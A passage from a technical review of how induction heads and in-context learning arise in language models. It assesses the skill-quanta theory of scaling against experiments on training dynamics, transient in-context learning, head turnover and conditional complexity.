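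This overlap is a more serious problem for additivity than the losses on tokens such as "Potter". Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1% with neither skill, 50% with either one alone and 80% with both. The first skill it learns then lowers the loss by 3.9 nats, and the second by 0.5. The gain from induction depends on what the model already knows, so it cannot be a fixed amount added to the gains from other skills.

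Models can also copy in more than one way. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models copied random sequences better than ordinary ones, but on sequences of 128 tokens they had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. Forming another induction head evidently helps less when something else already does the copying.

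There is much less evidence from removing heads in large models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute to test. Olsson and colleagues did not attempt this for their six larger models. Even for small models with MLP layers, they regard the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as only suggestive.

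*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and compared the effect on a copying test with that of removing 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia 160M and smaller in Pythia 410M, but weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2, other heads may have taken over, as they did in Singh and colleagues' small model, or GPT-2's second induction mechanism may have helped. Removing the MLP block in the same layer often did as much damage as removing the head, or more. This shows that copying depends on more than attention heads, but not that MLPs do the copying, because a whole block performs many functions.

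### Why the score is the same in small and large models

The additive quanta model can partly explain why small and large models end up with the same in-context learning score of about 0.4 nats. Let $p_k(i)$ be the use frequency of quantum $k$ at position $i$ in a text. If a model has learned a certain set of quanta, the score is

$$L_{50} - L_{500} = (b-a)\sum_{k\ \text{learned}} \big[p_k(500) - p_k(50)\big]$$

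Skills that help equally often at both positions cancel out of the score. Induction affects the score because it helps more often at the later position, where there is more earlier text to copy from. If larger models mainly add skills that cancel out, all models that have learned induction should have similar scores.

The measurements partly support this. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models gain their lead in the first ten tokens partly because they have learned more about the world and need less context. Around the 100th token, small models improved slightly faster than large ones, as if they were only then using information that large models had already used.

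But it is surprising that larger models don't add more skills that benefit from long contexts, such as the translation heads described above. Olsson and colleagues still find the constant score strange. They point out that 0.4 nats may be harder for a large model to gain, because it starts from a lower loss and has fewer easy improvements left. If so, the equal scores come from different skills in different models and do not show that induction brings a fixed gain.

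The size of the score suggests that induction helps more often than the narrow counts imply. The score rises by at least 0.25 nats during the phase change. At 2.5 nats per copied token, the share of tokens that benefit would have to be about 10 percentage points higher at position 500 than at position 50. The web-text averages of 1.2% and 6.3% are too low for that, but the 31.7% from the Pile is high enough to allow it. These figures come from different texts, so the comparison is only approximate.

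### Training without copyable tokens

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests more directly what depends on induction. It compares two models with a billion parameters each, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained with a method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on every token that completes a repeated pair. The name comes from the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once.

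The HAPAX model did not go through a phase change. Only one of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, rising gradually over 1,800 steps, whereas 12 heads in the ordinary model passed that level suddenly. As a control, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, ignoring as many tokens as for the HAPAX model but choosing them at random. This model continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model reached only 13.3%. Repeated pairs, and not just the amount of training text, therefore cause the phase change.

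The ordinary model's in-context learning score rose suddenly, as usual. But when the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly. The standard score thus mostly measures copying, which helps explain why it changes so little once a model has learned induction.

A selection of few-shot tasks shows which abilities suffered. The models saw five examples of each task before the question:

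| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first of five listed words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Find the person named in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb into the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 7.0% | 11.7% |

Without induction, tasks whose answer is in the question became much harder, but tasks that require a new answer did not, on the whole. Across 34 such tasks, average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. Function vector heads, which other researchers consider more important for few-shot learning than induction heads, still formed.

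This result supports the theory's assumption that skills are largely independent, because a model can miss the most visible step in training and still learn other ways of using context at about the usual time. It also counts against the suggestion that most few-shot abilities develop from induction.

The two kinds of skill still compete. In some tasks, the correct answer often appears among the examples, so a model can get it right by luck when it copies a label. When the researchers removed all examples with the correct answer, average accuracy fell to 15.1% for the ordinary model and rose to 22.1% for the HAPAX model. In judging whether a text is positive or negative, the ordinary model dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%, apparently because it kept choosing labels it had just seen, while the HAPAX model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

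Part of this contrast is due to the method. Completing a repeated pair is always wrong on the tokens that count towards the HAPAX loss, so training discourages copying instead of merely not rewarding it. The HAPAX model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, and six of its ten best-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Its loss on ordinary text was 3.76 nats after 5,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, but this gap overstates how much induction lowers the loss.

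The stricter version, which also ignores the loss on similar pairs, gave a less favorable result. With the correct answers removed from the examples, its average accuracy was 12.8%, below the ordinary model's 15.1%, although it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two models differed significantly. Ignoring more than half of all tokens probably removes useful training signal along with the copying, so the lower accuracy could come from lost training as much as from weaker induction. A control that ignores 52.5% of tokens at random would help separate these two causes.

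## Do induction heads stay once they have formed?

Once language models learn to continue repeated patterns, they seem to keep the ability for the rest of training, but the heads that provide it change. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the ability can fade. The skill-quanta theory predicts neither the change in heads nor the fading, because it treats learned skills as permanent.

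### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on a task with two possible solutions. Each sequence contained eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image whose label the model had to give. Some of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the sequence, as an induction head would. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the label in its weights, a strategy called in-weights learning.

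The main model had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each. To test copying, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random in every sequence, so stored labels were no help. To test the use of stored labels, they chose a ninth character that did not appear among the first eight, which left the model no label to copy.

Accuracy on the copying test rose early in training and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the other test slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout. Most runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Chan, Santoro and colleagues had stopped training in an identical setting after 500,000 steps, before copying accuracy peaked, so copying had looked permanent.

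Adding layers did not prevent the fading. Wider vectors, more characters and a moderately Zipfian distribution of characters slowed or delayed it. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. At suitable strengths, copying did not fade within the training time tested, and in-weights learning faded instead. With stronger penalties, copying faded again. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights than storing the labels does.

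How a network gets its depth also affects how well copying lasts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the fading in an ordinary 12-layer model. Copying lasted better in a model that started with four layers and grew to 12 by duplicating some of them, and in one that applied the same four layers three times. Both were worse at in-weights learning than the ordinary model.

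In-context learning can fade even in a model that never forms induction heads, as *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports for a one-layer transformer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the fading to underfitting. On this account, the network moves towards a memorised solution throughout training, but it first learns the simplest part of that solution, which resembles the general rule. If this is right, the network never learned a separate general skill that it could lose.

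### Heads that stay while their circuit changes

In a follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside a smaller network with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third for the network to identify, all drawn from 12,800 characters.

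Copying faded again, but the network still needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the sequence. The label could be next to the wrong image. The network used knowledge stored in its weights to choose between the two labels in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

Swapping the two labels in the test sequence showed which strategy dominated. Suppose that character A always had label 24 in training and character B had label 25. The test sequence pairs A with 25 and B with 24, and the network must then label A. A network that copies from the sequence answers 25, while one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. Copying dominated at first, and the hybrid strategy dominated at the end. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies, and the balance shifted gradually.

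The induction heads in the second layer remained after this change. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into checkpoints from any stage after the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as before. It was the first-layer heads that changed, switching their attention from the preceding token to the current one. The second-layer heads then found the label that belonged to the character in training rather than the one next to it in the sequence.

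The two strategies share the second layer, so they help each other as well as compete. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence so that only copying worked, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. However, a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy from data that ruled out copying did not start to copy when the data later allowed it.

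Singh and colleagues capture this in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a value of 1 for a perfect part, its loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \gamma\,a^2d^2$$

Here $a$ is the first-layer step that copying needs, $d$ is the one that the hybrid strategy needs, and $b$ and $c$ are the second-layer parts they share. The last term penalises having both first-layer steps at once. The loss is $\mu$ when copying is complete and $d=0$, and 0 when the hybrid strategy is complete and $a=0$. In the full version, $d$ is a longer vector and takes longer to learn, so copying forms first and the hybrid strategy later replaces it. If $\mu=0$, both strategies reach the same final loss, so copying stays.

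The researchers therefore tried to stop the fading by making the match exact. In the original task, the matching image in the sequence was usually a different drawing of the character in the query image. When they used the same drawing in both places, copying persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer one.

Ordinary text largely meets this condition, since the second "Mr" is the same token as the first. Text also keeps introducing pairs that a model cannot have stored, such as the names in a new story. Both are reasons to expect induction to last longer in language models than in these tasks.

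### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Permanence in a language model could mean that the model can still continue patterns, that the same heads still do this, or that those heads are still connected in the same way. The first claim has the most support, including the steady in-context learning score in Olsson and colleagues' models. The second is at best partly true.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples in a few-shot prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French. To identify them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts whose examples have correct answers. They then run the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled,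 replace the head's output with the recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The strongest induction heads and the strongest function vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But function vector heads still tended to have higher induction scores than most other heads, and induction heads tended to have higher function vector scores. This complicates removal experiments, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that encode the task.

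Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. Induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters. Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in models with 3 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. These results support that claim for predicting later text, but not for few-shot tasks in large models.

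Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

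One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex skill. Another is that these heads do several jobs, which spreads their attention and lowers their induction scores even though they can still copy. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still harms the model's performance. But that result comes from the finished model, so it does not show how the heads developed. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, which had almost no induction heads. Induction may therefore make function vector heads easier to learn, but it is not a necessary stage.

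The Pythia models did not lose induction when these heads changed. The average score of the strongest induction heads at each checkpoint levelled off or declined only slightly.

### Turnover in open models

The most detailed evidence on individual heads comes from Xu, who tested every head at each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu compared the heads that passed an induction test at two checkpoints, the first where any head passed and the last. Of all the heads that passed at either checkpoint, only 29–33% passed at both. OLMo only gained induction heads between the two, while the other models also lost some of their strongest ones. One OLMoE head's attention to the correct target fell from 156 times the baseline to about the baseline.

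A head that no longer attends to the correct target may still contribute to induction in some other way. Xu checked this by removing heads and measuring accuracy on sequences of random tokens with one repeated pair:

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy early on | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: all heads that dropped out | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: all heads that dropped out | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
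| OLMoE: one that became an attention sink | not reported | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE: one that became a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 points |

An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text. Heads that became sinks no longer contributed to induction. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and the one that Xu removed still mattered for induction. The standard induction circuit does not need such a head, because its induction head attends directly to the token after the earlier copy. OLMoE may therefore have come to rely partly on another circuit, as GPT-2 seems to, but Xu did not trace the connections between heads. The third claim, that the circuit stays the same, remains largely untested in language models.

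Xu concludes that the ability is stable while its implementation changes, but the accuracy figures make the ability's stability less clear. Removing the heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy by about 10 points early in training, so accuracy must have been at least 10% then, but it was only about 4–5% at the end. The models may have become worse at copying a pair that occurred once among hundreds of random tokens, even though some heads still attended to the right place. Copying in natural text need not have worsened, since the context there usually provides more support.

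The evidence is also limited. Aoyama and colleagues found only one open model family, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so the "early" heads in Xu's comparison may already have replaced earlier ones. Each model also comes from a single training run.

Kapl and colleagues seem to have found more continuity in a 3-billion-parameter model that grew by duplicating layers. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had only four layers. But they traced the final heads backwards, which cannot reveal early heads that later dropped out.

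### Copying that no longer decides the answer

A model can also keep the ability to copy but stop relying on it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave language models prompts that define endings for made-up words. Suppose "big" adds "or", "one" adds "um" and "many" adds "nak". After seeing "big one zud = zud-or-um", the model must complete "big many wug". The correct answer under these definitions is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the nearest example would answer "wug-or-um".

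Early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B depended more on the nearest example, but the word "many" in the question came to matter more between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model did not choose the right answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. The heads that most favoured the copied answer contributed 0.71 nats to it directly at 9 billion tokens, but less than 0.10 by 336 billion. Disabling such heads had as large an effect at about 1 trillion tokens as at 168 billion, so they still affected the output. Yang and colleagues chose these heads anew at each checkpoint and did not select them for induction, so the result concerns copying in general.

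In a separate test, disabling the 16 strongest induction heads in the fully trained Pythia 2.8B raised its accuracy at choosing the correct next ending from 18% to 49%, but made it worse at reproducing combinations already shown in the prompt. The induction heads were therefore still copying at the end of training, even where copying gave the wrong answer.

### What a yes-or-no entry can record

Fading may not affect the theory's scaling law. The derivation requires a reduction in loss to last once gained, but the network can change how it produces that reduction. In the experiments on fading, the training loss continued to fall because the network answered the same questions using another strategy. An entry that records only this reduction could stay at "yes" throughout.

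Such an entry would no longer describe a skill, though. Before and after the fading, the network gives the same answers on its training data but different ones when the labels are swapped. In the additive quanta model, the two versions of the network are equivalent. While both strategies are present, the network isn't well described as either having or lacking induction. In the two-layer network, the total amount of training when this period ended was almost seven times the amount when it began.

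For language models, it is still reasonable to treat the ability to continue repeated patterns in ordinary text as either present or absent, since most of the fading seen so far has been in artificial tasks. This approximation does not work for individual heads, which can start or stop contributing to the ability, or take on another function, while the ability remains.

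## Can amended versions of the theory explain induction heads?

Amended versions of the skill-quanta theory can explain why induction heads form later than expected from how often they are used, and why they form sooner when the circuit is easier. They do this by adding quantities, such as a skill's difficulty, that researchers have mostly fitted to known results instead of measuring in advance. Each amendment drops an assumption of the original theory: that skills are independent, that each token needs only one skill, or that networks learn every skill suddenly.

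### Skills that compete for the same weights

In the original gradient account, each skill progresses at its own speed, whatever else the network is learning. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that small networks often learn skills one after another, which they call the Domino effect. They trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task progressed rapidly only once the network had finished learning the common one, and it took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

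The training algorithm determines whether a common skill delays a rare one. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill progresses slowly but steadily. A simpler relative of Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Until a common skill is learned, its large gradient determines the sign for almost every weight, and the rare skill makes little progress. Adam's behavior falls between the two.

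Liu and colleagues describe this competition with a formula they call the Resource model. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has not yet learned, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $N_0$ stands for effort lost to noise. Each skill's share of the progress depends on its gradient relative to all the others. If nothing is lost and each skill is far more frequent than the next, almost all progress goes to the most frequent unfinished skill. This limiting case is the Domino model, in which every skill takes the same time $t_0$ and the $k$-th skill is complete at time $k t_0$.

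The Domino model changes the predicted scaling exponent for training steps from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$. In the original parity experiment, this raises the prediction from 0.29 to 0.40, closer to the measured value of 0.45. For Pythia, it makes the prediction slightly worse, raising it from 0.077 to 0.083, while the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06.

The Domino model does little to help the theory explain induction. With an $\alpha$ of 0.083, the tenth skill arrives after 12 times as much training as the first in the original theory, and after 10 times as much in the Domino model. The assumption of widely separated frequencies also fails, because the second skill would be almost half as frequent as the first. Most importantly, the Domino model still orders skills by frequency, so it cannot explain why language models learn individual word pairs before induction.

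The Resource model is more useful for explaining the effect of batch size. In this model, the number of updates a skill needs is a constant plus a term proportional to $N_0$, and Liu and colleagues found that smaller batches raise $N_0$. If $N_0$ were inversely proportional to batch size, the number of updates would follow the critical batch size formula. That formula fitted the three-seed measurements of induction heads better than a power law did. Competition between skills could therefore explain why induction heads don't form after a fixed number of examples or a fixed number of updates. But nobody has derived the critical batch size for induction from this model, so the model matches only the form of the curve.

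### Skills that build on other skills

Some skills are easier to learn after others. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had finished the other two. When the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which the other tasks do not help with, the network learned the replacement much later. So the delay in the original task came from its dependence on the other two, not just from competition.

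To include such dependence, they multiplied a skill's rate of progress by a factor that stays small until its prerequisites are in place. For a skill that needs skills 1 and 2, the factor is

$$(1-u_1)^{\gamma}(1-u_2)^{\gamma}$$

A large $\gamma$ keeps progress slow until both prerequisites are nearly complete. (The paper gives $\gamma = 0.01$, which would let the third skill start almost at once, so the value may be a misprint.) In one simulation, skill 3 depended on skill 2, which depended on skill 1. The network learned skill 1 first, then skill 2, then skill 3, even though skill 3 was the most frequent and skill 1 the least.

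Induction could be such a case, needed more often than any single word pair but learned later because it depends on something else. But not every skill learned earlier is a prerequisite. In Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain experiment, the models learned to count single symbols first, and this delayed the induction head.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give a more extreme example of dependence. They extended the parity problem into a skill tree, with simple tasks at the bottom and a task that combines them above. Each of four simple tasks was the parity of 4 bits, and the combined task was the parity of all 16. They trained 40 networks on all five tasks in equal amounts and 40 on the combined task alone:

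| Training data | Networks that learned the combined task |
|---|---|
| Four simple tasks and the combined task | 27 of 40 |
| Combined task only | 0 of 40 |

The successful networks usually needed at most 200 million examples, of which 40 million were of the combined task. The others saw 2 billion examples of the combined task, 50 times as many, and none of them learned it. The original theory predicts the opposite, because the combined task was five times as frequent in the unsuccessful networks' data.

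One explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to discover a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with one hidden layer were slower, and 19 of 40 succeeded. They still did better than networks that saw only the combined task, so reusing earlier results in a later layer cannot be the whole explanation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and do not claim that real tasks depend on each other this strongly.

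Induction seems to depend less strongly on other skills. In Singh and colleagues' character task, networks learned induction even though attending to the preceding item was useful for nothing else. A previous-token head that is already useful for something else may speed up the learning of induction, but that head and the induction head can also form together during training.

### Demand and conditional complexity

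*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines a skill's frequency and difficulty in one formula. Its example is a network that has to compute $x^8$. Even if every training example requires this, it may be much easier for the network to learn squaring first and apply it three times. The skills a network has already learned therefore affect how hard the next one is to learn.

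The derivation starts from a single update. Suppose that a fraction $p_q$ of examples require quantum $q$, which Minniti and colleagues call its demand. On average, each of these examples moves the weights towards a working version of the skill at a rate $s_q$, and all other examples cancel out. With learning rate $\eta$, the progress per update is then $\eta\,p_q s_q$. If the weights have to move a distance $d_q$ before the skill works, the number of updates is

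$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q} = \frac{\kappa_q}{\eta\,p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}$$

The ratio $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity. It is high when the solution is far away or when examples push the network only weakly towards it, and it changes as the network learns other skills. If every quantum has the same conditional complexity, the formula reduces to the original gradient account.

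Minniti and colleagues tested that special case with 64 parity tasks, each involving two bits. The tasks should have been equally hard, and their frequencies followed a power law. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of ρ = −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency therefore predicts learning order well but imperfectly, even when the tasks appear equally hard. The tasks shared a pool of 32 bits, and the researchers think this overlap still affected the timing.

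In a deeper hierarchy of 60 functions, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, with an exponent of 0.98. Each additional level multiplied learning time by only 1.14. These functions were much easier to learn out of order than the 16-bit parity, so a skill's position in a hierarchy does not by itself determine its conditional complexity.

Frequency can also change which skill a network learns first. In a two-level version, each "child" task combined its "parent" task's answer with a new parity. The networks always learned the parent first when children were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents. When children were five times as frequent, the networks learned the child first in 73 of 96 cases, apparently by solving it directly. A skill that looks like a prerequisite for another may therefore be only one way of learning it.

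### Applying the formula to induction

The smeared-key experiment is the clearest evidence for conditional complexity. The smeared key makes the previous-token head unnecessary, which shortens the distance $d_q$ and probably makes each example more helpful, while the demand for induction stays the same. The formula therefore predicts that induction heads form earlier, as Olsson and colleagues found. An ordinary one-layer model lacks the necessary information, so $\kappa_q$ is effectively infinite.

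The formula can also accommodate word pairs, but only if induction is much harder to learn than they are. Induction must have more than 60 times the conditional complexity of a pair that makes up 0.1% of text for a network to learn that pair first. This is plausible because an induction circuit, unlike a stored pair, has parts that depend on each other.

The amended theory could also explain why reliability mattered more than frequency in Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text. When copying is usually wrong, $s_q$ is small and induction takes longer to learn. But this explanation counts a skill's benefit as part of its complexity, so "complexity" then covers everything that affects learning time except frequency.

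Difficulty that grows with rarity could also explain why Pythia improves more slowly over training than the original theory predicts. If the $k$-th quantum has a conditional complexity proportional to $k^{\delta}$, the scaling exponent for training becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha+\delta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.083, the measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 require a $\delta$ between about 0.3 and 1.2. The hundredth skill would then be roughly 4 to 200 times as hard as the first. There is no independent measurement of difficulty to check this range against.

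### Can complexity be measured in advance?

To calculate $\kappa_q$, researchers need to know which change in the weights would build the skill, and they usually find this out only after a network has learned it. Induction is easier because they already know the circuit, so they could measure how strongly the gradient at an early checkpoint points towards it.

One difficulty is that the formula treats $s_q$ as constant until the skill is learned. In an induction circuit, $s_q$ starts near zero and grows as the parts improve together. The product model of the circuit shows how much this matters. Suppose that a skill has three parts of equal strength, and that the smeared key supplies one of them:

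| Starting strength of each part | Time until the product reaches 0.1, three parts | Two parts | Speed-up from removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 | 3.5 | 28-fold |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.2 | 7-fold |

The same simplification of the circuit could speed up learning by a factor of 28 or 7, depending on the starting weights. A useful forecast would have to account for those weights as well as the network's design.

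Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments raise a related problem. Supplying attention to the preceding token barely helped, but supplying the entire previous-token step did help. Either could count as "knowing" the prerequisite, and the theory does not specify which should lower the conditional complexity of induction.

Researchers have either avoided measuring complexity or estimated it after training. Minniti and colleagues designed their parity tasks to have matched complexity. They also trained a small transformer to write numbers as English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and extracted candidate quanta from its checkpoints. Candidates that appeared later tended to be rarer and to have a lower ratio of demand to complexity, as the theory predicts. But to estimate complexity, they counted how many groups of weights changed while the network learned each candidate. They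 call this count a simple proxy, and it is only available after training.

Liu and colleagues adjusted their model more directly. To reproduce the slow learning of the independent four-bit parity task, they gave it an effective frequency of 0.0045, although the task was as common as the others. The curve then matched only the first 2,000 steps, so they raised the value to 0.08 for the rest. They say that working out skills and dependencies from training curves is extremely challenging and remains an open problem.

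### Tokens that need several skills

The original theory already allows for polygenic tokens, which can reconcile gradual loss curves with skills that are learned suddenly. To predict the surname after "Mr" in a story, for instance, a model might use its knowledge of common surnames, its tendency to repeat recent words, and induction. If it learns these at different times, the loss on the surname falls in several steps, and with enough small steps the curve looks smooth.

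Minniti and colleagues show such steps in an artificial task. Each answer was 0 if two hidden bits were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. One that can compute a single bit has a loss of 0.5 bits, because that bit determines the answer half the time and the network has to guess otherwise. In one of the 32 tasks, the loss settled near 0.5 after about 750 training steps, once the network had learned one of the bits. The network first answered every test case correctly after 11,400 steps.

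Polygenic tokens therefore mean that the theory can't simply add up the loss reductions from each skill. Here the second skill the network learns lowers the loss more than the first (0.5 bits versus 0.31), whereas copying lowers it less when a model can already guess the word.

Polygenic tokens also make it difficult to interpret sudden drops in loss between models of different sizes. The original evidence from language models compared one training run per size. In the January 2026 essay *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, Michaud reports checking several runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. Many of the apparent drops on individual tokens depended on the seed. A larger model may therefore predict a token much better than a smaller one only because of its seed.

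This result weakens the claim that all networks learn the same quanta in the same order. The loss depends only on the number of quanta learned if that claim holds. Learning could still be discrete, because a network with limited capacity might learn some rare skills in one run and different ones in another, each of them suddenly.

Induction is much more reproducible. Induction heads formed at about the same point in training across Aoyama and colleagues' random seeds, so they may be a poor guide to the rare skills that supposedly produce most of the scaling law.

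Polygenic tokens are a testable explanation for smooth curves only if tokens that depend on the same quantum share a step in their losses. If surnames, variable names and technical terms all depend on the induction quantum, the loss on each should drop when the induction heads form, whatever the rest of its curve looks like. Researchers could test this by choosing the tokens and the expected step before looking at the losses.

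### If only some skills are sudden

The weak quanta hypothesis is that networks learn some skills suddenly and others gradually, so it drops the original theory's claim that all learning is discrete. This fits early training, when induction appears suddenly but memory of word pairs can improve gradually.

The number-naming transformer also suggests a mixture. Minniti and colleagues measured how much each layer's training helped individual predictions over time. A description in which each component was either on or off for a given prediction explained 45% to 53% of the variation. A description with the same number of components that allowed partial and negative effects explained 75% to 79%. So a large part of what the transformer learned did not fit the on-off description, even though the task follows a short list of rules.

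Abilities other than induction can also appear suddenly in language models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and others studied syntactic attention in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. According to Aoyama and Wilcox, these attention patterns emerged suddenly, and scores on a grammar test rose soon afterward.

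Aoyama and Wilcox found the same sequence in Pythia. Syntactic attention jumped at around 512 million tokens, and grammar scores rose sharply right afterwards. In-context learning improved most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, when induction heads emerged. These appear to be two separate transitions, with the syntactic one first, which is further evidence against induction being the first quantum. In their small GPT-2 models, both kinds of attention emerged by about 64 million tokens, and the checkpoints were too far apart to separate them clearly.

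Grammar as a whole does not behave like a single quantum. In the GPT-2 models, grammar scores rose between 4 million and 1 billion tokens, with a short pause around the phase change. Syntactic attention patterns emerge suddenly, but Chen and others found no significant correlation between their strength and grammar scores across 25 BERT models with different random seeds.

The hidden breakthroughs of Kangaslahti and colleagues are other candidates, but they cannot show how common sudden steps are, because the definition of a breakthrough also fits gradual learning.

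Liu, Sun and colleagues made a larger comparison in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026). They tested language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or putting it into capitals, and 38 tasks that combined simple ones. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then translation and harder combinations. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both.

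This supports the idea of a shared, partly hierarchical order, but not the idea that frequency causes it. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, learned from very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. Either the tasks are about equally common in both mixtures, or their difficulty matters more than their frequency. The study did not measure how often the training data required each task, so it does not show which explanation is right.

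The results also depend on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the orders agreed much less. A skill learned all at once should pass both kinds of threshold at nearly the same time. The disagreement suggests that many of these tasks improve gradually, although weak models that never learn a task also contribute to it.

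The study was not designed to measure suddenness. Its checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, and induction heads form within the first few billion, so the entire phase change would fall before the first checkpoint. Copying emerged first, as one would expect if it depends on induction heads, but the study provides no evidence about how those heads form.

There is thus good evidence that models learn some other skills suddenly, as they do induction, but not that sudden learning is typical. The weak quanta hypothesis is compatible with all of these findings, but it predicts very little about induction because it does not specify which skills are learned suddenly.

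### Sudden jumps without quanta

A rival view attributes sudden learning to a network's layers rather than to a list of skills in the data. Minniti and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Saxe and others that explains plateaus and rapid transitions in deep linear networks. These networks only multiply and add, so they cannot carry out anything as complicated as an algorithm.

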